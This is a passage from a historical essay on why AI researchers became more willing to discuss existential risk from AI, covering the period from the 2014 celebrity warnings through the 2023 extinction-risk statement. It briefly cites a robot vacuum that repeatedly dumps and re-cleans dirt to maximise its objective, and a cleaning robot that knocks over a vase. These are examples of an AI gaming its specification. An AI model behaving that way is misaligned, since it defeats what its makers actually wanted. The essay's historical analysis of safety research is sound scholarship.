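Elon Musk, who ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second message that day, he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one.)

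Answering questions at an MIT event on 24 October, Musk said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, "it's probably that", meaning artificial intelligence (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). The Live Science headline omitted both qualifications. He also said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and compared its makers to the man in horror stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported that Musk also wanted international regulation, a proposal that drew less attention than the demon remark.

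Stephen Hawking gave his most famous warning about AI in an interview that aired on 2 December 2014, in answer to a question about his speech software. He had motor neurone disease, and Intel had just built him a new system for writing and speaking that used a basic form of AI. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he replied that primitive AI had proved very useful but that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) likened the scenario to the *Terminator* films.

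To balance Hawking's warning, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chat program Cleverbot. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and thought the result would probably be good. But he also said that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than humans would help them, ignore them or conceivably destroy them.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates followed on 28 January 2015 (Engadget, *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, 2015). During a public question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates expected machines to do many jobs before they became superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. He expected their intelligence to be strong enough to worry about a few decades later. He said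 he agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned" (Quartz, *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*). In the same session he promoted a Microsoft project that used AI to remember things for people.

Musk's October remarks, Hawking's interview comments and Gates's reply were all answers to questions, and none were longer than a few sentences. A researcher who read only the headlines would have seen three famous men, none of them AI researchers, state a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. Bostrom's book gave the reasoning, but at much greater length.

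### Puerto Rico

Before Gates spoke, many leading AI researchers had discussed the subject at "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised it, with support from Tallinn and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). To encourage candour, the organisers admitted no reporters and shared nobody's statements without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015), so anyone worried about a silly headline could speak freely.

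Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked in AI. They included Russell, DeepMind's three founders, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI's sceptical panel six years earlier. The group photograph shows nearly eighty people, including Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president; Mitchell and Boden from the 2009 panel; Hibbard, who had attacked the panel; and Vinge, whose ideas had helped to prompt it. Calo, one of the doubters in Love's article, also attended. Murray Shanahan held a chair in cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, but few others in the photograph were known for building robots.

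The organisers gave superintelligence one three-hour session, late on the Sunday, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and Vinge sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the danger for years. Other sessions covered jobs, the law, and how and when human-level AI might arrive, so researchers who found the intelligence explosion embarrassing could truthfully say they had come to discuss other subjects, such as liability for driverless car crashes.

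### A letter that sceptics could sign

An open letter came out of the meeting within days. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

The text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long and mostly cheerful. The signatories noted steady progress in AI, called an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable", and recommended research on how to get these benefits while "avoiding potential pitfalls". They wanted AI to be robust and beneficial, which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not use the words "risk", "danger", "superintelligence" or "extinction". The only precedent they named was the sceptical AAAI panel.

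Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) described the research in a companion paper with the same title as the letter. They put near-term topics first, including unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and carmakers' legal liability. They then listed four kinds of problem for computer scientists. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets them doesn't still behave badly. Security means keeping attackers out, and control means that people can correct a system after it has started running.

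A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a flawless proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, or if ψ is not what its makers wanted. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The fault, as with Wiener's war machine, is in ψ, because the vacuum cleaner's makers should have asked for a clean floor.

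Russell and colleagues only then turned to machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks, and they discussed them only as a possibility. They observed that researchers disagreed widely about the chance of success, but few would confidently call it negligible, given how badly such predictions had gone before. They cited Rutherford's "moonshine" and Richard Woolley, the Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. They argued that a small chance was enough to justify a modest amount of research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. The comparison is generous to their case, because insurers know how often houses burn down and nobody could calculate this risk, but they were asking for very little.

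One of their long-term topics was a machine that rewrites itself many times. Its makers would like a proof that each new version is as safe as the last, but a result in logic by Kurt Gödel implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove another system of similar power reliable without contradicting itself. This problem gave mathematicians something to work on, which Ng would soon say was lacking.

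Researchers could agree with the letter that AI systems should do what people want, even if they considered superintelligence nonsense. An engineer already wanted that from a driverless car. A letter about extinction would have required signers to believe that superintelligence was possible and might go fatally wrong, and perhaps to admit that their own work was bringing it closer. The actual letter also helped the field's image by describing AI as successful, and it called for more research, which few professors oppose. Russell and colleagues quoted two AI researchers, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who had argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody could make them credibly safe. If they were right, researchers worried about AI's reputation had a reason to sign.

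Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed, as did Mitchell and Etzioni. The AAAI reprinted the letter in its own journal, *AI Magazine* (2015), and by press time it had nearly 7,000 signatures, many from AAAI fellows. The institute's page now shows 11,251. But the wording was so mild that a signature is weak evidence that the signer feared a catastrophe.

Newspapers read the letter differently. Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, complained of "harrowing headlines", including one about an ominous warning from top scientists. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, a Popular Science columnist looked for the letter's most ominous passage and found it "not ominous at all". He called the BBC's headline a falsehood. The episode must have confirmed what many researchers already believed about speaking to the press, since the press had reported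 even a letter without the word "risk" as a warning of doom.

On 15 January Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. According to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he did so because "all these leading AI researchers" were saying that AI safety was important. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as law and economics.

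The institute chose 37 projects that summer, with extra money from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study of how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control" and $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre. According to University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), Bostrom's institute expected its share of the joint grant to make it the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that even the largest such institute could be quite small.

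### The sceptics reply

Brooks and Ng argued most fully that the danger was too remote to work on, and other critics soon joined them. On 5 March 2015, Fortune magazine published *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), which presented five people who thought the worries overblown. Only three of them addressed machines turning on people or escaping control. Of the other two, David Autor, an economist, discussed jobs, and Deborah Johnson, an ethicist, discussed human responsibility for drones.

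Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, was the most definite. "There is no existential threat," he said, at least for the coming decades, and people could easily change direction if one appeared. This assumes that they would notice in time, which Wiener had doubted in 1960. Littman took some dangers seriously, such as trading programs that crash the economy, but called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. On losing control of machines, Horvitz said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen", because people would be proactive about how they used AI. He had helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting and signed its letter, which was consistent with his view because the precautions he expected people to take would require research.

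That month Bengio, one of the leading figures in deep learning, told a writer for Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) that claims of extreme danger could confuse the public and might turn away investors and students. He also feared that "crazy people" who believed the claims might target researchers. In 2023 he explained his earlier attitude by saying that he had expected advanced AI to be a long way off and had looked the other way. The two accounts are compatible, since in 2015 he seems both to have disbelieved the warnings and to have wanted to protect the field.

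Outsiders' lack of expertise annoyed people as much as their conclusions did. When Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak added his own warning, a critic wrote in TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that he, like Musk, Hawking and Gates before him, was "poisoning the well" because he feared something he did not truly understand.

In *Don't think of a Killer Robot*, a statement to a panel at that summer's IJCAI, Subbarao Kambhampati (2015), an AI researcher at Arizona State University, complained that the press had gone from calling AI a disappointment to announcing that it would take over. He said AI researchers had been "complicit to a certain extent" and should emphasise the benefits of AI rather than dwell on safety and security. The organisers of the next year's conference considered the public mood and deliberately chose the theme "Human-Aware AI" over anything about stopping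 risks. Kambhampati did not want professional societies to tell their members what to think. He wanted them to host informed debate on all sides, which the British AI society had not done for Warwick in 2000.

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its satirical Luddite Award for 2015 to "alarmists" who had warned of an AI apocalypse. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, so the label was a strange one for a group that included Musk, the head of a rocket company. The think tank could give the award without explaining why the warnings were wrong. Ridicule had damaged Warwick's reputation, but Musk and Hawking had much less to lose from it.

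### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to find out what senior researchers believed. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured as distinguished researchers. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Eighty fellows answered.

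| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of the 80 fellows |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He considered anything more than 25 years away beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 92.5 per cent of the answers as supporting his view.

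Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked respondents only for a date, not whether they saw a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and was surprised that this was taken to mean he saw no danger. Bostrom expected later dates than his own surveys suggested, and had written in his book that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. His survey of the most-cited researchers also agreed with Etzioni's poll, since more than half the respondents thought a 50% chance of even a merely human-level machine was more than 25 years away.

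Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, asked about harm in his survey. More than half of those most-cited researchers saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also objected to the complaint that people who warn about AI forget its benefits, comparing them to nuclear engineers, who can study meltdowns without forgetting that electricity is useful.

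They were right on the main point, because a disaster expected in forty years is still a disaster. But the "more than half" they cited may have been as few as 15 people, since only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers had replied to Bostrom and Müller. They also suggested that Etzioni could as well have announced that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That reads too much into the answers, because a fellow who doubted that it would ever come but did not want to say "never" could only choose "more than 25 years". Etzioni's poll does show that hardly any of these researchers expected superintelligence soon, which is useful to know but was not in dispute.

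Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He maintained that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, and agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. An insider had also asked for anonymity in 2014, when explaining why people avoided the subject.

### What the roboticists did

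Roboticists had their own grievance, because the public pictured the danger as a robot. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, wrote in *Nature* in 2015 that she and her colleagues spent dinner parties "explaining that we are not evil". Later that spring, *Two critiques of media about our future with robots*, published on Robohub, welcomed a newspaper article on the "fearmongering" of well-known technologists. The article set their fears beside the robots then preparing for a search-and-rescue contest, which made the fears look foolish, as robots had for decades.

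Many roboticists did sign a letter warning about weapons. Siegel (2015) reported on 27 July 2015, in *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking join call for ban on artificially intelligent weapons*, that scores of AI and robotics experts had called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons", those that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute also released this letter, at the same IJCAI where Kambhampati complained that the press was writing about little else.

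Researchers could sign the open letter on autonomous weapons without predicting anything about superintelligence. The signatories thought that such weapons were years away rather than decades, and feared that once armies had them they would become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators. They also warned that AI weapons could provoke a public backlash against the whole field, a concern British roboticists would have recognised from the quarrel over genetically modified food. The same concern for the field's reputation that had kept researchers quiet about machines taking over gave them a reason to speak publicly about weapons.

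Some people who followed robotics closely criticized the letter. Four days later, Siegel (2015), in *Tech and Science leaders confront strong AI with bold PR*, reported a commentator's complaint that its authors overstated how near human-like AI was and understated the autonomous weapons already in service. He suspected them of "publicity-mongering" for their own commercial work.

That December, Noel Sharkey, who campaigned against killer robots, launched the Foundation for Responsible Robotics with several robotics experts. Sharkey said that governments were "rushing headlong into the robotics revolution" while acknowledging its hazards only in words. He meant unemployment, inequality and the erosion of rights, and the foundation planned to bring engineers, lawyers and social scientists together to advise policymakers. OpenAI launched at almost the same time, with Musk among its backers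 and a billion dollars in pledges. Its founders wrote about what should happen when human-level AI arrived, a subject the roboticists did not address.

Sean Welsh, a doctoral student in robot ethics, compared the two organisations in the World Economic Forum's *Should we be concerned about the safety of AI and robotics?* and hoped they would help cure an epidemic of "AI panic and robophobia". He thought robots more likely to become "innocently dangerous idiot savants" than overlords bent on domination. He meant this as reassurance, but Wiener and Bostrom were worried about powerful machines that do harm without malice.

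On 28 December 2015, Perlongo (2015) shared an article from the British newspaper The Observer with Robohub's readers in *Robot panic peaked in 2015*. According to the summary in e-flux's *Is panic over robots and artificial intelligence justified?*, the newspaper asked several experts whether people were right to fear that robots would take their jobs and eventually enslave them. Robohub added no opinion at the time, but its contributors gave theirs the following November in *Public perceptions of robotics and AI, what’s your pet peeve?* (2016).

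Most of the seven contributors complained about hype. Kassie Perlongo, the site's managing editor, was tired of seeing pictures of the Terminator beside news of each advance. Audrow Nash, who directed a robotics podcast, said that anyone who tried the latest machine-learning methods would see how far they were from general intelligence, and that people should choose their experts carefully. Hauert, a prominent roboticist and Robohub's president, had recently tried to buy flying robots that could work as a swarm, and found the same problems she had had as a doctoral student six years before. She also objected to people who used robotics as a gimmick to raise money "for institutions that would like to prevent a robopocalypse". Researchers had long feared that talk of catastrophe would lose them grants, but by 2016 Hauert was complaining that it brought grants to other people.

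Frank Tobe, who edited a trade publication, was less dismissive. He too blamed the media for preferring the threatening version of every story, but he thought software that could write new software really was "a combination of threatening, fascinating, and disruptive".

### Asilomar, eight years on

In early January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI's panel had met in 2009. The story of the postdoc and the professor comes from this conference. The participants agreed on 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90 per cent of them. CSER, whose three founders all took part, reported more than 1,500 signatures by 31 January (CSER, 2017). Musk and Hawking also backed the principles, according to *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race* (Kirkpatrick, 2017). The institute eventually counted about 1,800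 AI and robotics researchers and some 3,900 other people among the signatories.

Several researchers discussed the principles under their own names. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists interviews with Bengio, Selman and the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan. It also invites readers to comment on whether people can prepare for the risks of superintelligent AI.

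The first five principles concern research, and one is that developers should not cut corners on safety to win a race. The next thirteen cover ethics, including privacy, human control and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five concern the longer term. Since researchers had no consensus, the signatories agreed not to make strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. They accepted that advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth. They wanted strict safety and control measures for any system designed to improve or copy itself rapidly, and held that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all of humanity rather than one state or organisation.

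The twenty-first principle refers to "catastrophic or existential risks", words that do not appear in the 2015 letter. The AAAI's panel had wanted to reassure the public about such outcomes. Eight years later, researchers were willing to sign a statement that people should plan for them. Sceptics could sign it too, because it required only efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", which meant almost no effort for someone who thought that impact was close to zero.

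## What moved researchers: famous names, better machines or organised funding

Writers who have tried to explain why researchers became more willing to discuss machine catastrophe have mostly credited celebrities, better machines or money.

Famous names, better machines and organised funding often explain different changes. Newspapers gave machine catastrophe more attention, researchers found that they could discuss it without losing standing, and some of them came to believe in the danger. Any of these can happen without the others. A professor whom a reporter calls about Hawking's latest warning has to respond, but she may still think the warning is silly.

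### Celebrated outsiders

Galanos (2019) argues in *Exploring expanding expertise* that celebrities moved researchers. Galanos, the sociologist who also interviewed British specialists about hype, calls these celebrities "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field who speak publicly about another, in which their knowledge is questionable. Hawking's authority came from cosmology, and Musk's came from cars and rockets.

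AI had a technical revival after 2010, and prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs then began to call it an existential threat. Galanos follows their statements through the press from 2014 to 2018 and traces their effect on government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. AI experts were largely absent from these debates, and Galanos recommends that governments include them.

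The Independent's May 2014 headline, which named Hawking and left out Russell, fits this description of the press. But it also shows that an expert could take part and still go unnoticed, so the "absence" of experts may partly reflect what newspapers chose to print.

The argument is weaker as an explanation of what happened inside the field. If famous outsiders changed researchers' minds, earlier ones should have had some effect too. Wiener was famous in 1960, and Joy's essay of 2000 was widely read, yet hardly any researchers followed either. Selman recalled that when he co-chaired the 2008–09 panel, AI researchers felt that warnings from outside the field were "too alarmist". Many were just as irritated in 2015. Hawking was better known than Joy, and perhaps fame only changes minds above some level, but nobody has identified a researcher who says that Hawking or Musk convinced him. The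 celebrities did make the subject harder to avoid, because reporters now wanted researchers to comment on it.

Their ignorance of AI may matter less than Galanos suggests. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about the long-term future of AI are mostly about history and how technology changes. Knowing today's systems in detail does not settle what a machine as capable as a person would be like, since nobody has built one. On this view, Hawking and a vision researcher were equally well placed to guess how the century would go, though the headlines implied that Hawking was better placed.

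### Machines that began to see

At the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, Selman attributed the change mainly to better machines. He said sentiment had shifted "among a good fraction of AI researchers" in the five years since the AAAI panel because machine perception was starting to work.

Selman saw programs that could label photographs as a reason to reconsider superintelligence, because perception had been holding back the rest of AI. Once software could supply the facts that people had been typing in, researchers could apply their existing methods for reasoning and planning to real scenes.

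Selman's example was RoboBrain, a project to build a shared store of knowledge for household robots. A robot learned from video to recognise what a person was doing and anticipate what they would do next. It then used existing planning methods to assemble sequences of hundreds of actions. Selman hypothesised that combining perception, learning, inference and planning in this way would be "a game changer".

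Deep learning also changed how far off human-level AI seemed. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in an annual contest to identify objects in photographs. The network could make five guesses for each picture, and all five were wrong for about 15 per cent of pictures, against about 26 per cent for the next best team. Selman took deep learning's success as evidence for what he called Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", the idea that machine intelligence depends above all on computing power. Researchers who had assumed that human-level AI needed several new ideas, each perhaps a generation away, had now seen an old idea succeed because computers had become powerful enough. Selman also pointed to Google, Facebook and Baidu, which were investing on a scale new to the field.

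If Selman was right, the change should have begun around 2012 or 2013, before the celebrities spoke, and been strongest among people whose own machines had improved. Roboticists such as Hauert and Brooks fit the second prediction well, since their machines had improved much less and they were harder to persuade than their colleagues in machine learning. Celebrity does not explain that difference, because both groups could read the same interviews with Hawking.

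But Ng and LeCun worked on the methods that had improved most and still thought human-level AI was a long way off, so seeing the progress first-hand was evidently not enough to change their minds. Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists differ in temperament rather than on technical points, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed" (quoted by Fisher and Severini). Temperament might explain why Hinton and LeCun disagree, but it can hardly explain why Hinton changed his own mind in spring 2023.

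Selman's testimony has weaknesses. He gave no figures, and his audience had accepted an invitation to discuss this subject. Musk also spoke in the same session. Scientists also like to think that evidence changes their minds, and may overlook the influence of a famous name or a grant.

Ethan Fast, who studied newspaper coverage with Horvitz, had nearly the opposite impression. He wrote in HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* that experts had become "increasingly skeptical" that radical progress was near, while the public had grown more worried. As a typical expert view, he quoted LeCun, who said researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. Fast cited no survey of experts either.

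Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows partly reconciles the two, since few fellows expected superintelligence soon but most did not answer "never". Selman had said only that more researchers saw human-level AI and beyond "as approaching", which could describe someone who expects it in forty years. He was also describing a belief about timing, and a researcher can expect very capable machines soon and still expect them to be harmless. Selman reported no consensus on what to do about them.

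### Institutes and grants

Donors and organisers may have changed the field by making machine catastrophe a subject people could study for a living. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which is critical of the movement, illustrates this with a hypothetical computer science student who joins a reading group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about the future of AI, and decides to work on its risks. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

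The study examines four ways the movement spreads its ideas: online communities that offer career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. These support one another. Forecasts that AI is coming soon give students a reason to choose the recommended career, the online communities connect them with colleagues who accept the forecasts, and prizes pay for their first piece of work.

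Organised funding mostly brings new people into the field. Average opinion shifts as worried newcomers join, even if no older professor changes her mind. If funding was the main cause, the change in opinion should have followed the funding and appeared first among younger researchers.

Funding was tiny at first. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates how much organisations spent on explicit attempts to reduce existential risk from superintelligence.

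| Year | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.3 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did almost all the work on the dangers of AI in 2014. Yudkowsky had founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* dates MIRI's turn to the dangers to 2005, and notes the criticism that few people at either institute had a background in technical AI research. Most AI researchers therefore ignored organised work on the danger for most of a decade.

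By the end of 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, but they employed very few people. MIRI, still the largest technical group, had seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. The spending figures are rough. AI Impacts assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, so the total rose whenever somebody left a non-profit for DeepMind, even if their work stayed the same. The count also left out mainstream computer scientists who worked on verification or control for other reasons.

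These dates rule out money as the cause of the change that Selman described. He spoke at the start of January 2015, and the whole field had spent $1.75 million in 2014. Musk announced his $10 million later that month, and AI Impacts assumes that the grant winners spent none of it until 2016. Musk also said he was giving the money because leading AI researchers were already calling safety important, so in this case the researchers' change of mood came before the money.

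Money probably did more to make the change last. In 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened. By Campos and Schiff's figures, Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million in the field by 2023, paying for fellowships, conferences, academic research and courses for young researchers. Researchers could now list a grant for AI safety on their CVs, when they would once have had to hide an interest in the subject from their professors.

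Campos and Schiff credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, with helping to bring AI safety into mainstream academia. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, a problem a student could work on without mentioning extinction.

But much of the new field grew up outside the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and lost some of academia's strengths as a result. The field's growth is therefore poor evidence that established professors had changed their minds.

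### Thirty years of The New York Times

Newspaper coverage can be used to check the dates. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) examined the more than three million articles The New York Times had published since January 1986. They searched for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and found more than 8,000 that mentioned AI. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance and optimism, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

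One concern on the list was humans losing control of powerful AI systems, and Fast and Horvitz gave Skynet, the rogue network in the *Terminator* films, as an example. An article counted if even one worker ticked this box for one paragraph. Fast and Horvitz then divided the number of such articles in each year by the number of articles about AI. This corrects for AI coverage having grown a great deal, which would have raised a simple count even if reporters were no more worried than before.

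Counting a label when only one worker ticked it is a lenient standard. They tested it on another concern, military uses of AI, by reading the ticked paragraphs themselves. When they required two workers to agree, every label was correct, but they missed about 40 per cent of the real cases. When they required only one, they missed none, but about one label in five was wrong. They accepted those errors because some concerns were so rare.

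Loss of control was rarely mentioned. The share of AI articles that mentioned it was more than three times as large in recent years as in the 1980s, but Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. If workers made mistakes at the same rate as they did for military uses, more than forty of those mentions were errors. In a year when the newspaper published few articles about AI, two or three mentions could noticeably change the share.

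As a check, they trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The trend looked much the same, so the rise probably did not just reflect the choices of one newspaper's editors.

Coverage of AI in general began to climb in late 2009, more than four years before Hawking, Russell and colleagues published their warning. The share of the newspaper's articles that mentioned AI was over four times as large in 2016 as in 2009, according to HackerNoon. The famous warnings therefore cannot have started this growth. Fast and Horvitz did not claim to know what did, but noted that it followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI's meeting at Asilomar.

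The timing of the worry about loss of control is less certain. Fast and Horvitz say only that it grew "in recent years". One of their examples comes from the same 2009 story about the AAAI panel, so reporters had taken up the subject well before 2014. The word "doomsday" is among the keywords most associated with AI in 2010–2015, but that period includes both the celebrity warnings and the four years before them. Their results fit either a steady climb from 2009 or a small early rise followed by a jump when Hawking and Musk spoke. There are so few mentions a year that even exact yearly figures might not show which happened.

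Even a perfect graph of news coverage could show only when machine catastrophe became news. That is relevant to Galanos's argument, but researchers may have changed their minds earlier or not at all.

Press coverage of AI also changed after the release of a better machine, ChatGPT, in November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people each read 400 sentences from news articles that mentioned danger, half from before the release and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 per cent by one reader's count and from 31 to 67.5 per cent by the other's. But the increase seemed to come mostly from mentions of specific misuses, such as fraud. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) describes a similar pattern in Sweden, where articles about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT and articles about long-term risks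 increased more modestly.

When machines improve, journalists mostly write about the harm they can already see, so someone else has to make the argument about extinction. Bostrom made it at book length in 2014, and Hawking gave a widely quoted one-sentence version.

### Russell and other insiders

Researchers may have listened most to other researchers. Many had learned AI from Russell's textbook, so critics could not dismiss him as they dismissed Musk and Wozniak. He also spoke out before Musk did, and when someone of his standing speaks early, colleagues who don't want to speak out alone have less to fear.

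Selman's slides contain a small sign of Russell's influence. On how to involve the AI community, Selman recommended building safeguards into AI systems, and he credited Russell with the phrase "Friendly AI by design". "Friendly AI" was originally Yudkowsky's term, and he had used it for more than a decade without much effect on university departments. By 2015 Selman, one of the field's senior figures, was recommending it to his colleagues under Russell's name. The evidence is one line on one slide, which credits Russell with a research direction but doesn't show that he changed anyone's mind.

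Bengio read the argument in Russell's book but came to believe it only years later, because of ChatGPT. This suggests a limit to Russell's influence. Bengio is one person, but few others have described their change of mind so carefully.

The causes also reinforced one another. A national newspaper published Russell's argument because of Hawking's name. Bostrom's book alarmed Musk, the support of leading researchers persuaded him to pay for grants, and the grants gave more researchers a reason to take part. Which cause seems most important therefore depends on where in this sequence one starts.

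In the talk *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos also gives an insider a large role in later events. Galanos credits Hawking and Musk with popularising doomsday scenarios between 2014 and 2018, but treats Hinton's later warnings as part of a fundamental shift in the field. Galanos also divides AI researchers into two camps. Researchers who built systems from symbols and rules remembered the AI winters and often criticised talk of existential risk, while those who built neural networks had long avoided the name "AI" and took it up again once their methods succeeded. This division may describe the groups, but it does not predict individuals' views well. Russell and Selman made their names in reasoning and search, and LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thought the danger remote.

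Politicians came to cite insiders as well. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it" (quoted by Fisher and Severini). Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many of the papers' claims unsubstantiated. They nevertheless observe that the support of acclaimed scientists gives the subject considerable legitimacy.

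Researchers can accept machine catastrophe as a legitimate subject without agreeing with the warnings. After more than ten years of publicity, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answered the title's question: "Our survey suggests not".

### Evidence that would decide the matter

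The best evidence of what moved researchers would be interviews with the same people every year or two from about 2008 onwards. Surveys of different people each time cannot show whether researchers changed their minds or worried newcomers joined the field. Nobody seems to have conducted these repeated interviews at the time, and interviews now would depend on memories influenced by events since 2022.

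Letters and emails do not have that problem. The AAAI panel did much of its work by email, and several of its members also attended the Puerto Rico meeting. If they sounded more worried in their messages in 2012 and 2013, Selman was right about the machines. A change in the second half of 2014 would suggest that Bostrom, Russell or the celebrities influenced them, and the messages might show whom they were quoting. If nothing changed until the summer of 2015, when the Future of Life Institute chose which projects to fund, the grants would look more important than they do now.

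A historian could use the records of those grants to test the effect of money directly, by comparing researchers who narrowly won one in 2015 with researchers who narrowly missed out. If those who missed out went on to study AI safety anyway, the grants mostly supported an interest that researchers already had.

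## How far the norm has changed, and whether the change did harm

A researcher who talks freely about human extinction may still think it very unlikely, or may think it quite possible but worry more about faked videos, which already exist. Signed statements and on-the-record remarks show what researchers feel able to say, but surveys are better for finding out what they expect to happen and what worries them most.

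### From one sentence to a proposed ban

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the signatories included many of the most notable scientists in AI. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but LeCun did not.

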